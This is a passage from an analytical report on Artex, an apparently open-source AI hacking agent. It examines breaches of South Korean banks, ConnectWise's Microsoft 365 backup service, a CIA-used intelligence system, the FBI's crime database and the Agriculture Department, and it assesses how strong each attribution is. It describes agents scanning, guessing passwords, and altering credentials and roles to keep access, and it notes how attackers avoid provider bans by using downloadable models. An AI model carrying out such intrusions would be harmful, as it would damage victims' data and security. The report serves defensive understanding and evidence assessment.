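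Critics answer that attackers get the same benefits and don't need anyone's permission. The FBI says that Artex lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex intrusions against several targets at once. Some older evidence suggests that ease of use matters most. In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, traced 129 publicly available offensive tools through malware samples and published reports. He found that criminals and state-backed groups both used them widely, but rarely adopted tools that took a deeper understanding to operate. Litvak suggested that developers make their tools more complicated to deter unskilled attackers. Artex was designed to be easy to use, and an AI agent can probably also operate some of the difficult tools that used to deter people.

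Criminals can also adopt these tools quickly. Ankura reported in September 2025 that they were already using HexStrike AI against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix networking products. The period just after a disclosure is dangerous because many organisations have not yet installed the fix. A defender who tests with the same tool finds the problem sooner but still has to fix it, often on systems that can't be switched off during working hours. An attacker needs to find only one organisation that hasn't finished doing so. Publishing such tools openly may therefore help attackers more than defenders in the first days after a disclosure, even if it helps both about equally over a year.

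The hardest part of the argument to settle is what would have happened without Artex. The espionage group that Anthropic described in 2025 had built its own framework, and HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI were both public before Artex came out, so capable attackers would have managed without it. Artex probably mainly helped people who could not have built such a system themselves and might otherwise have used a rival tool or given up. No public data show how large each group is.

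Withdrawing a published tool has now failed at least twice to take it out of circulation. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in November that the Chinese security company ThreatBook had discontinued the tool after attackers abused it, but that independent forks remained available. Selling a tool only to screened customers would give its maker more control at first. The history of Cobalt Strike suggests that this delays misuse and makes it more expensive but doesn't prevent it, which may still be worthwhile. Developers have to choose this approach before the first release, because they can't screen users once the code is public.

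GitHub has played a small part in Artex's spread. The developer took the original down, but at the end of November YAC News could still point to forks on a list of GitHub projects. GitHub's rules have expressly allowed "dual-use" security tools since June 2021, when the company rewrote them after researchers objected to a decision it had made that March to remove code demonstrating flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. The rules still forbid using GitHub in direct support of an attack, for example to deliver malicious programs to victims. Artex doesn't fit that description well, since an attacker downloads it once, then runs it from another server. A stricter rule would have to distinguish Artex from the many scanners and testing programs that security staff download from GitHub every day, and nobody has proposed an obvious way to do that.

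The companies that make the models have more influence over a running copy of Artex, because it can do little without a model. Anthropic and OpenAI ban accounts they catch, as they did after the Mexican intrusions, and limit access to their most capable security models. Сизов suggests that Artex appeals to people who can't get those models, though it is only loosely comparable to them, since it is only as capable as the model its user connects. Bans and restrictions make attackers' work slower or more expensive, but they apply only to the company's own service. The FBI found that most of the attackers whose copies analysts examined were using models from other companies. DeepSeek has also released many of its models for anyone to download and run, and account bans can't stop people from using those copies.

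## Attacks on Asian banks and on the software company ConnectWise

Artex became widely known through thefts of data from South Korean financial firms, which came to light in the week before its developer withdrew the tool. On 1 October 2026 Shinhan Bank apologised for a breach affecting about 25,000 customers, as Lee (2026) reported in *Shinhan Bank hit by data breach affecting 25,000 customers*. The intruder bypassed the bank's authentication and took names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. In 66 cases the data included a resident registration number, the national identity number that South Koreans normally keep for life. Shinhan blocked outside network addresses, suspended the affected services and let customers check whether their data had been taken.

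KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, two of the country's other large commercial banks, reported breaches the next day, and so did BNK Busan Bank. Kookmin counted 119 affected customers and Hana 89, according to *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). By 4 October the breaches had spread to non-bank lenders.

On 14 October the Financial Services Commission, the main financial regulator, said that attacks since the start of the month had hit 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) lists savings banks, credit-finance companies, electronic payment providers and cryptocurrency businesses among the victims. If the banks' early figures were correct, only about a quarter of the records came from Shinhan, Kookmin and Hana, and most came from firms that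 got less attention.

The FBI later gave a figure of about 67,000 people. The totals may differ because one person can appear in the records of several firms, or because the FBI used an earlier count. The commission counted 16 firms hit by "suspected" AI-agent attacks, so investigators did not necessarily find Artex at every one.

Banks hold data such as incomes and loan limits in their loan-application systems. This would fit the FBI's observation that Artex does well against partner portals and sales-support systems.

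### The South Korean response

President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation on 4 October and told officials to devise countermeasures (Lee, 2026, *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks*). Two days later the financial authorities issued a consumer alert at the "caution" level and began a month-long effort to prevent fraud (Jun, 2026, *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*). The stolen data makes fraud a reasonable worry, because a caller who knows someone's name, income and loan limit can pose convincingly as a loan adviser.

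Regulators also reviewed security at 555 financial firms by 8 October and found deficiencies at 130 of them. They planned wider reforms that would make chief executives and boards more accountable for security. The banks promised to invest more in AI-powered defences. CrowdStrike blamed weak security for letting the hacker in, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). If CrowdStrike is right, fixing the deficiencies at those 130 firms would probably improve security more than buying new AI products.

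### CrowdStrike's unidentified attacker

On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported that the company had found servers connected with a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which an unidentified attacker stole data. CrowdStrike believed that the attacker spoke Chinese and that the breaches took place between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker used Artex to find weaknesses and break into particular services.

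CrowdStrike also found personal details while analysing the servers and the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools. These suggested that the attacker might be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). However, Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link. The details could belong to someone whose account or identity the attacker had borrowed, or the attacker could have made them up. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, denied knowledge of the incidents.

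Some news coverage went beyond the evidence. The headline of Coker (2026), *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, called the attacker Chinese, although the evidence pointed only to a Chinese speaker. Two weeks later, the same reporter wrote of a "China-based threat actor". CrowdStrike's evidence also doesn't establish that one person was behind all 16 breaches. It links one set of servers to several institutions, and by October anyone could have been running a copy of Artex.

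### Japan

Traces of Artex also appeared in attacks on Japanese companies in October, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which summarises research by the cloud-security company Wiz. Greig describes the Japanese victims as financial institutions and says the attacks caused national scandals in both countries, but names none of the firms.

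Since April 2022, Japanese law has required businesses to tell the country's privacy regulator about leaks of personal data that probably result from wrongdoing. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The October figure is about 52 reports a day, more than seven times the spring rate.

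Many of the 830 breaches are suspected of involving AI. The number of reports may exceed the number of attacks, because a break-in at one supplier can oblige many of its customers to report. Publicity about the Korean banks may also have led some companies to check their own systems more closely and find older intrusions. Even so, an eightfold rise is hard to explain by better reporting alone, and something about the attacks themselves had probably changed. The figures don't show how much of that change was due to Artex.

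### What ConnectWise sells

ConnectWise is an American company that sells mainly to managed service providers, which run computer systems for other organisations. Its Cloud Backup product, formerly called SkyKick, copies data out of Microsoft 365, which many organisations use for email, documents and meetings. Each organisation has a separate area of Microsoft 365, called a tenant.

A backup program has to be able to read a tenant's mailboxes, files and staff directory to copy them, and to change them to restore a copy. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that whoever holds the program's credentials gets the same access to every tenant that has approved the program, without a user's password or a code from a phone. ConnectWise kept the credential in its own tenant, so even a customer with excellent security could be exposed. This is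 why intruders find it attractive to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which they break into a supplier to reach its customers.

ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*, or on 16 October, according to McCallion (2026), in *ConnectWise breach*. On 17 October, the company discovered that someone had gained unauthorised access to the identities that its Cloud Backup applications use to sign in. It took Cloud Backup, SaaS Security and Cloud Management offline. Palmer (2026), in *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*, reported that the company was still investigating whether unknown attackers had full access to its clients' systems.

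The shutdown cut off thousands of managed service providers, according to *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026). ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had reached the backups, which it had encrypted and stored separately. Cloud Backup returned on 28 October, after 11 days, according to *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026). Each provider then had to approve the service again for every client, which took 5 to 10 minutes per tenant. For a provider with 200 clients, that would take 17 to 33 hours.

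ConnectWise had said by 20 October that it had seen "no successful threat activity" in its own environments. A day later, it acknowledged Microsoft's findings and the extensive use of AI to compromise its Microsoft 365 tenants, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. The company may have meant its internal network at first, or it may have learned more overnight.

### Microsoft's attribution to Storm-0940

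On 21 October Microsoft attributed the compromise to a group it calls Storm-0940. Microsoft uses "Storm" numbers as provisional names for groups it is still learning about. It says Storm-0940 has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. The group had been using Artex since September against hundreds of organisations, including governments, defence companies, banks, chip makers and think tanks.

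Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the attackers as a state group in its title and as aligned with the Chinese state in its text. This is a stronger claim than "likely Chinese", the wording TechSpot had quoted from Microsoft. "Aligned" could cover government employees, contractors, or hackers whose targets happen to suit Beijing.

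Microsoft's evidence linking the attack to Storm-0940 was a match between network addresses. ConnectWise had published the attack's source addresses, and Microsoft had seen the same ones in its own investigations of the group, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. The match was only days old, which makes it stronger evidence than an old match would be, because rented addresses pass from one customer to another. Storm-0940 had used the same servers for a password-guessing campaign that ended on 14 October, and turned to ConnectWise the next day, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*.

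Huntress, another security company, independently saw something similar. The address used to sign in to ConnectWise customers' systems on 15 October had been used to guess passwords at four law firms on the two previous days. This is good evidence that the same people carried out both operations. The claim that they are linked to the Chinese state rests on Microsoft's earlier work on Storm-0940, and matching addresses cannot confirm it.

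It is less clear how much Artex contributed to the original theft from ConnectWise. Microsoft credits the tool with speeding up scanning, password guessing and the misuse of the stolen access in customers' tenants. Greig, Kapko and Coker do not explain how the attackers got the credential, a step the rest of the attack depended on.

### How many customers the attackers reached

In its most widely repeated sentence about the attack, Microsoft said Storm-0940 used Artex to reach over 2,250 tenants and attempt 2,900 sign-ins a minute. The two figures seem to come from different operations. Kapko attributes the peak of 2,900 a minute to a password-guessing campaign before the ConnectWise attack. That campaign was unsuccessful, with more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to 327 accounts at eight organisations over four days.

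At the peak rate, 151,000 attempts would take only 52 minutes, so the software ran far more slowly for most of the four days. Nearly 98% of the activity consisted of replies that an account had locked, according to Greig, so the agents spent most of their effort on accounts that had already shut them out. The figure that many reports used to illustrate the danger of Artex describes a burst of guessing that ordinary account lockouts largely defeated.

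Sources differ on what the figure of 2,250 tenants means. Microsoft used the word "reach", Coker wrote that the group had attempted to sign in to that many, and the FBI wrote that the compromise had "enabled access" to them. Microsoft did not say how many customers the attackers had compromised, and noted that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean they saw or stole data. The firmest public number comes from Huntress, which had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by the evening of 16 October. The true number may well be higher, since Huntress could confirm only the cases it had evidence of.

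Huntress saw the intruder move from one tenant to the next within seconds, and attributed this to a script working through a list of targets. A simple script can do this without AI, so the speed of the sign-ins is not itself evidence that AI was involved. Microsoft describes a larger role for AI agents, which is compatible with Huntress's account because an agent can write and run a script. According to Microsoft, agents in some tenants went on to survey the system, change applications' credentials so that they could return, and alter user groups and administrators' roles. These later steps are better evidence of AI than the speed of the sign-ins, because they depend more on what the intruder finds in each tenant.

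Microsoft says that in several cases across the wider campaign, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. In its November alert, the FBI gives the same figure and credits it to the same source as its ConnectWise figures. The bureau was probably repeating Microsoft's finding, so the alert shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Microsoft also says that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, although the group secured lasting, privileged access at "many organizations". The three-hour figure comes from some of the successful intrusions and doesn't describe an average attempt.

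### Attempts on other software suppliers

Suppliers other than ConnectWise also came under attack. IntelFusions reports that Wiz found someone running Artex had spent October trying the login systems of several IT and software companies. The agent looked for ways around authentication and tried to reach the data these companies hold for their customers. Wiz described these as attempted supply-chain compromises.

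According to IntelFusions, Wiz said in its October research that this activity "overlaps" with Storm-0940 because the servers, tools and patterns of attack were the same. By 23 November, *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), also written for Wiz, attributed the attempts to Storm-0940 itself. The shared servers are the strongest evidence of the three. Shared tools are weak evidence when the tool is Artex, and similar patterns of attack may come from the program. *Agentic Attacks* warns against treating all Artex activity as one campaign, since many unrelated people run it.

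Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, called the ConnectWise attack "one of many" and wrote that a wave of AI-driven attacks had been under way since early October. The security company Zscaler reported on the same day as Microsoft that attacks using Artex had hit dozens of industries in several countries.

### Other groups that use Artex

Other groups took up the tool during the autumn. On 29 October, CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that a group it calls Vapor Panda had used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model in an espionage campaign against several high-value targets. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it connects with China. Security companies name groups independently, so Vapor Panda may overlap with a group that Microsoft tracks under another name.

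A week later, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) described a financially motivated group, Storm-3358, which had begun using Artex against financial organisations in October. This group and CrowdStrike's attacker in South Korea targeted the same industry at about the same time, but that is not enough to conclude that they are the same.

On 25 November, a day after the first reports that hackers had breached a system used by the CIA, Microsoft published a longer list of six groups in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026): Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Crystal Typhoon, Salt Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for Chinese groups and "Sleet" for North Korean ones. Salt Typhoon is the best known because US agencies believe it breached at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024 (Greig, *Microsoft: China's Salt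 Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, 2026).

Microsoft says that these groups used Artex to speed up "existing workflows" for surveying networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. This is a modest claim, since these established hackers already knew how to do these things. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, adds that, according to Microsoft, hackers using Artex sometimes went from a first probe to privileged access within minutes.

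"Use" of Artex can therefore mean very different things. In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft described agents changing settings inside victims' tenants. In South Korea, CrowdStrike found the tool among the equipment of someone who had stolen data. For Salt Typhoon and the North Korean groups, Microsoft gave only a general description, which could apply to scans and password attempts that failed. That description is good reason to think these groups have Artex and run it, but it doesn't establish that Artex got them into any particular network, and it is no evidence that any of them broke into the system used by the CIA.

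### Criminals and spies with the same tool

The FBI calls the South Korean attacks financially motivated, and the stolen data fits that motive, since criminals can sell names, incomes and identity numbers or use them for fraud. Storm-0940 wanted access, and a single credential from a backup service gave it a way into many organisations at once. The group could decide later which ones were worth pursuing.

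The espionage group Storm-0940 used to be more patient. In October 2024 Microsoft described the group using passwords that a network of hijacked routers had collected by guessing. In about 80% of cases the network tried each account only once a day, which made the guessing very hard to notice. Two years later, 48 accounts each received more than 1,000 failed attempts within four days. Some slow guessing continued, but the group had clearly accepted a much higher risk of discovery. Perhaps it expected agents to get in somewhere before anyone could respond, as they did with at least some targets.

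The attacker in South Korea may have spent a long time preparing or practicing, and so was not obviously hastier than Storm-0940. Censys found that this person's files were already on the open internet in mid-August, about six weeks before Shinhan's announcement. The clearer difference is that Storm-0940's agents altered credentials and roles so that the group could come back, while the Korean cases, as far as the regulators described them, were thefts of data.

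The criminal campaign affected 16 firms and about 100,000 records, if one attacker or several working the same way were responsible for them all. In the ConnectWise attack, the intruders entered at least 162 customer tenants and service was interrupted for 11 days, but there is no public total for stolen data. The damage may outlast the interruption, because restoring Cloud Backup did not remove anything the attackers had added to a customer's tenant. ConnectWise advised its customers to search their own systems for unauthorised changes.

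## The breach of an intelligence system used by the CIA

On 24 November 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a computer system that the CIA and at least two other US intelligence agencies use. Dustin Volz, Tyler Pager and Julian E. Barnes wrote the story, which The Straits Times also published as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The Associated Press (AP), Nextgov/FCW and the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop confirmed the breach through their own sources the same day. The evidence for the breach is fairly good, but the evidence that the hackers used Artex is much weaker, because it comes from unnamed people who told the Times and Nextgov what they believed.

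### What the system does

The system analyses open-source intelligence, which comes from material that anyone can read or buy. (The term is unrelated to open-source software such as Artex.) The Times described a computer network that searches public, unclassified material for useful insights. Open-source intelligence in general can draw on news, social media posts, commercial satellite images and data sets from private brokers, but nobody has published a list of what this system holds.

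The agencies most often named as the system's users are the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the other US intelligence agencies. The Times, AP and CyberScoop did not name the system or explain who runs it.

### What officials said

The CIA declined to comment to the Times, CNN and CyberScoop. However, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), an unnamed CIA official told the Washington Examiner that "there was a disruption to an unclassified network", but that the agency had resolved it and classified systems were not affected. An unnamed ODNI official said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems". Backus and Miller (2026) reported in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* that the FBI referred questions to the CIA, which did not immediately reply.

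Neither official was quoted as saying that anyone had broken in. A faulty software update can cause a disruption as easily as a hacker can, and the word was especially ambiguous that week because a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had just been offline for days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said a failed update appeared to have caused that outage. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, nevertheless counted the NSA among the agencies that had suffered intrusions.

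CyberScoop wrote in its summary of that article that the CIA and ODNI "confirmed" the breach. According to the article itself, the CIA declined to comment, ODNI did not immediately respond, and the confirmation came from an unnamed source.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*, noted that ODNI was one of the affected agencies and that the White House had just made Clayton its acting cyber director as well. Two days before the Times published its story, he appeared on several news programmes to calm the public about the recent outages. ODNI had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring, though this doesn't make its statement false.

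### What unnamed people told reporters

Most of the public account comes from anonymous sources. The Times cited US officials and others familiar with the matter, who said the breach had exposed some unclassified information but had not put classified material at risk. In *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (WDBO, 2026), AP cited one person, who lacked permission to speak by name and said the issue was over. In *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, DiMolfetta (2026) of Nextgov cited one person who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption was resolved and had not affected classified systems. CyberScoop's source said the exposure was limited and that "no other systems are currently at risk".

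These accounts may be less independent than they look. CyberScoop's source referred to "our classified networks", which suggests that the source worked at one of the agencies. That person, Nextgov's second source and the CIA official who spoke to the Washington Examiner all used the word "disruption" and stressed that classified systems were safe. They could be the same person, or several people working from the same prepared answer. Even so, the agencies had little reason to invent a breach of their own system, and the Times had several sources.

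The reports differ on which agencies the breach affected. AP's source mentioned only a CIA system, while CyberScoop and Nextgov named the CIA and ODNI. Two of the Times's sources added the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyses satellite images for the government. The NGA did not respond to the newspaper. According to Backus and Miller, an early version of the Times story also said that information at other government agencies was believed to have been exposed, but the passage they relayed did not name those agencies.

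According to Inquisitr, Fox News reported that the CIA, ODNI and the FBI were breached on the same day the previous week. Some of CNN's sources thought the CIA incident was unrelated to the hack of an FBI database, while Fox considered the question open. Two Pentagon officials told Fox that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, had not been breached.

That denial is hard to reconcile with two other claims. The NGA is part of the Defense Department, so if the Times's sources are right, the breach affected at least one of the department's agencies. Both the denial and the sources could be right if NGA analysts had accounts or data on a system that another agency runs, since the hackers could have reached these without entering the NGA's own network. Nextgov also reported that hackers had recently used Artex in an intrusion into the department's Cyber Defense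 Command, which protects military networks, according to Stanciuc. The Pentagon officials may have been referring only to the previous week's events. The department disclosed a breach in the weeks before CISA's alert of 1 December, but it is unclear whether that was the same incident.

### What nobody has said

ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted that, as of 25 November, nobody had said publicly how the hackers got in or what software flaw, if any, they used. Nobody had published technical traces that other organisations could look for on their own networks either.

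The dates of the intrusion and its discovery are also unclear. The Times reported that the agencies had "recently discovered" the breach, but not how long the hackers had been inside. Fox's sources said it "struck" on a day in the previous week, which could be when the hackers entered or when somebody found them. The published accounts are consistent with a stay of a few hours or of several months.

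The largest unknown is what the hackers took. "Exposed" may mean that they copied the information, looked at it, or only had access to it. AP and the Times both said it was unclear which information was involved, and *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) said this was still unclear on 5 December. Officials said they had resolved the issue, which may mean that they removed the intruders and restored the service, but they can't take back anything the intruders had already copied.

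The agencies may know far more than they have disclosed. Intelligence services rarely describe how they detected an intruder, because that would help others avoid detection.

### The evidence for Artex

The Times wrote that the intrusion was "believed to have been carried out by hackers who used" Artex, and attributed this to "some of" the people familiar with the matter. It did not say how many there were, what their jobs were or why they believed it. Nextgov also reported that the hackers were believed to have used Artex, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, an entry in an online register of AI incidents. ThreatRoundup noted that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed it.

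The strength of this evidence depends on what the sources had seen. If investigators found Artex's characteristic traces in the system's logs, the identification could be fairly strong, though not conclusive. It would be weak if the sources only inferred that Artex was used because the attack was fast and Artex was in the news. The published reports don't show which is closer to the truth.

Nobody has published evidence for this breach comparable to the list of network addresses that let Microsoft and any other company check the ConnectWise attack against their own records. Accepting the link to Artex therefore means trusting the judgement of unnamed people, as relayed by reporters.

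Only two of the four news organisations that confirmed the breach also reported that the hackers used Artex. The other two, AP and CyberScoop, had their own sources but did not mention it. This omission is not evidence against Artex's link to the breach, because their sources may not have known which tool the hackers used or may not have wanted to discuss it.

Many other sites have repeated the claim without adding evidence. The Bureau of AI's entry cites two articles, one of which draws on the Times and the other partly on Nextgov. The entry marks the evidence as press reporting only. It also classes the breach as an event in which an AI system led to actual harm, a classification that depends on the unnamed sources being right about the tool.

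IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) pointed out that news of the breach came 11 days after the FBI's alert about Artex. This doesn't show that the agencies ignored the warning, because the 11 days run to the newspaper story rather than to the breach itself. If Fox's sources were right and were describing the day of entry, the hackers got in about a week after the alert, which left little time for a large organisation to act. If the hackers entered earlier, the warning may have come too late to keep them out.

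### From the tool to China

Two of the Times's sources said early signs, "including the use of Artex", suggested China might be responsible, but the newspaper said investigators did not yet know. By 4 December, officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had entered the system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

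The use of Artex is poor evidence of a link to China, because so many unrelated people were running it by November. It was also uncertain whether the hackers had used Artex at all. The sources implied that other signs pointed to China but did not describe them to the Times.

There are better reasons to take the suspicion seriously. A system for analysing public information is more likely to attract a foreign intelligence service than someone who wants money, although agents that scan the internet indiscriminately could have found it by chance. China-linked hackers were also already using Artex on a large scale. In late October, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reported CrowdStrike's finding that the group Vapor Panda had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries and compromised 140 sensitive targets in 11 days. This makes a Chinese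 operation with Artex quite plausible, but it doesn't connect Vapor Panda or any other group with this breach.

### Why unclassified material can still matter

Much of the information in such a system is available to anyone. Ben Bernstein, who manages cybersecurity advisers at Huntress, told CyberScoop that the value to an adversary lies in seeing what the CIA and ODNI do with it. Someone who can see what analysts search for and which topics they follow learns about US "intelligence priorities and blind spots" without opening a classified file.

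If analysts began to look up one shipyard every day, a foreign government that saw those searches would learn that the shipyard interested the United States and could hide what was going on there. It might also learn which subjects nobody was searching for. If it knew which websites and data sources the analysts relied on, it could try to plant false information in them.

The purchased data can be sensitive too. The Times noted that information from data vendors can be highly revealing, especially when combined with other data, and AP made a similar point about combining open-source material with secret intelligence. In a 2022 report that ODNI declassified in 2023, a panel advising the office found that commercially available data covered nearly everyone and included details that governments could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. The panel warned that such data could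 make blackmail and harassment easier in the wrong hands.

Under a 2009 executive order, US officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals a connection that the separate items don't. The officials who spoke about the breach said it involved no classified information, and there is no public evidence that they were wrong. But an intruder who copied enough unclassified material might find some of those connections.

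Bernstein added that these systems are hard to protect because they must stay connected to the public internet to work. The point is sound, although Huntress sells security services and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

How much harm the breach did depends mainly on whether the hackers reached the records of analysts' searches or only the material the agencies had collected. A foreign intelligence service could learn a great deal from a year of search records but would learn very little from old news articles. CyberScoop's source said the exposure was limited, which is some reason to expect less harm, but did not say what it was limited to.

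ODNI's assurance that there had been no disruption to critical capabilities concerns whether the agencies could keep working. It does not rule out spying, because hackers who want to spy generally try to avoid disruptions that could expose them. The assurance also depends on what counts as critical. In March 2024, ODNI and the CIA published a joint strategy for open-source intelligence titled *The INT of First Resort* ("INT" is the agencies' shorthand for a type of intelligence). If analysts do turn to open-source material first, the system may matter more to their daily work than readers would expect of an unclassified system.

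## The FBI and Agriculture Department breaches and the question of who was responsible

News of two other federal breaches came out in the days before the Times reported the CIA breach. On Monday 16 November 2026, part of the Agriculture Department sent a notice of a breach involving the systems that pay farmers. On 20 November, CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of a national police database. Two weeks later, US officials told the Times that China-linked hackers had most likely carried out all three intrusions.

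### The FBI's crime database

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is a database that American police forces use to share information with each other and with the FBI, which has run it since 1967. By 2015 it held about 12 million active records and handled more than 12 million searches and updates on an average day. It covers fugitives, missing people, criminal histories and stolen property (*FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) also lists suspected terrorists, people under protection orders and people who appear to have broken immigration law. Police routinely use the database at traffic stops to check whether a car is stolen or its driver is wanted.

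Sources told CNN and AP that the attack took place on Thursday 19 November, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). CNN published its story the next day. It would be unusual for an agency to discover a breach and for the news to leak within a day, so the hackers may have got in earlier and Thursday may be when the FBI noticed them.

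The FBI declined to comment to AP. It had made no public statement about the database by 4 December, according to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of AI breach of CIA, FBI and USDA* (2026). The closest to official confirmation came from President Trump, who told Fox News on 21 November that "we just heard about it" and that it was "not good". He gave no details.

It is not publicly known what the hackers saw or copied. Sabin points out that a breach of the NCIC doesn't necessarily mean the hackers reached the whole database. Neither Sabin nor AP reported that police had lost access to it.

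Hackers could also do harm by changing records, although nobody has reported that these hackers did. An NCIC record alone doesn't give police legal grounds to act. Officers must first check it with the agency that entered it, which would probably expose a false warrant. That safeguard wouldn't catch the deletion of a real warrant, because the officer's search would find no record to check.

A foreign intelligence service might want the database to find out whether US authorities were looking for its own people. In 2013 The Washington Post reported that the Chinese hackers who had broken into Google a few years earlier had reached a database of accounts under court-ordered surveillance. But criminals would also want to know whom the police are looking for, so the choice of target doesn't point clearly to spies.

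Sabin called this the FBI's second hack in three months, after the criminal gang ShinyHunters claimed in September to have stolen two terabytes of data on employees and job applicants. Greig called it the second incident of the year, but it may be the third. AP notes that in March the FBI disclosed "suspicious activities" on an internal system that holds information about surveillance and investigations.

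### The Agriculture Department

The Agriculture Department breach affected Farm Production and Conservation, which runs farm subsidies and loans. Its notice of 16 November described a breach involving mapping, payments and contracting, according to a source in ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). The systems were to stay shut down until further notice. *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) quoted an email saying that the department's cybersecurity centre had "uncovered a security incident".

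The department's staff took the systems offline, so the outage doesn't show that the hackers wanted to stop payments. They may have wanted to steal data or money, or they may not have known what they had found. The department also reset every database password, according to *USDA Cyberattack Hits System That Pays Farmers, Officials Say* (Henderson, 2026). This suggests that the department thought the intruders might have stolen credentials, which is common in all kinds of intrusions.

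Ryan Marquardt, vice president of the Iowa Farmers Union, told ABC News on 20 November that the shutdown seemed to be in its fifth day, just when farmers were selling their crops and animals, repaying loans and finishing their annual accounts. He wanted to know what information the hackers might have accessed. DiMolfetta and Heckman had reported the day before that it was unclear whether the hackers had taken any.

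Richard Fordyce, the under secretary in charge of the affected part of the department, told reporters that the cause was a "cyberthreat" and not a "software update". He expected most systems to be working again by the end of that day or, failing that, over the weekend. This is the best confirmed of the three breaches because he spoke under his own name and contradicted the explanation of routine upgrades that the administration was giving for many of that month's other outages. He was not quoted as naming a tool or a culprit.

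Weak security may partly explain both breaches, though neither the FBI nor the Agriculture Department has said how the hackers got in. Sabin cites a report from earlier in 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that 13 of 24 major agencies had reported significant deficiencies or material weaknesses in their information system controls.

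### The attribution of 4 December

Dustin Volz, Julian E. Barnes and Glenn Thrush reported the attribution in the Times on 4 December. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) reports that officials had become "more confident" since November that China-affiliated hackers were responsible. That phrase doesn't indicate how confident they were by then.

The attribution is less certain for two of the three breaches. Officials were "quite confident" about who breached the intelligence system used by the CIA. Some officials and experts thought China-linked hackers using Artex were probably responsible for the police database and Agriculture Department breaches, according to Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. Others may have disagreed or had no view, and outside experts may not have seen the government's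 evidence.

A 2015 directive on analytic standards for US intelligence agencies defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%. Officials talking to a reporter don't have to follow that scale, but if they did, they were allowing at least a one-in-five chance that they were wrong about the FBI and Agriculture Department breaches. "Quite confident" isn't on the scale, and the directive treats confidence separately, as a judgement about how good the underlying evidence is.

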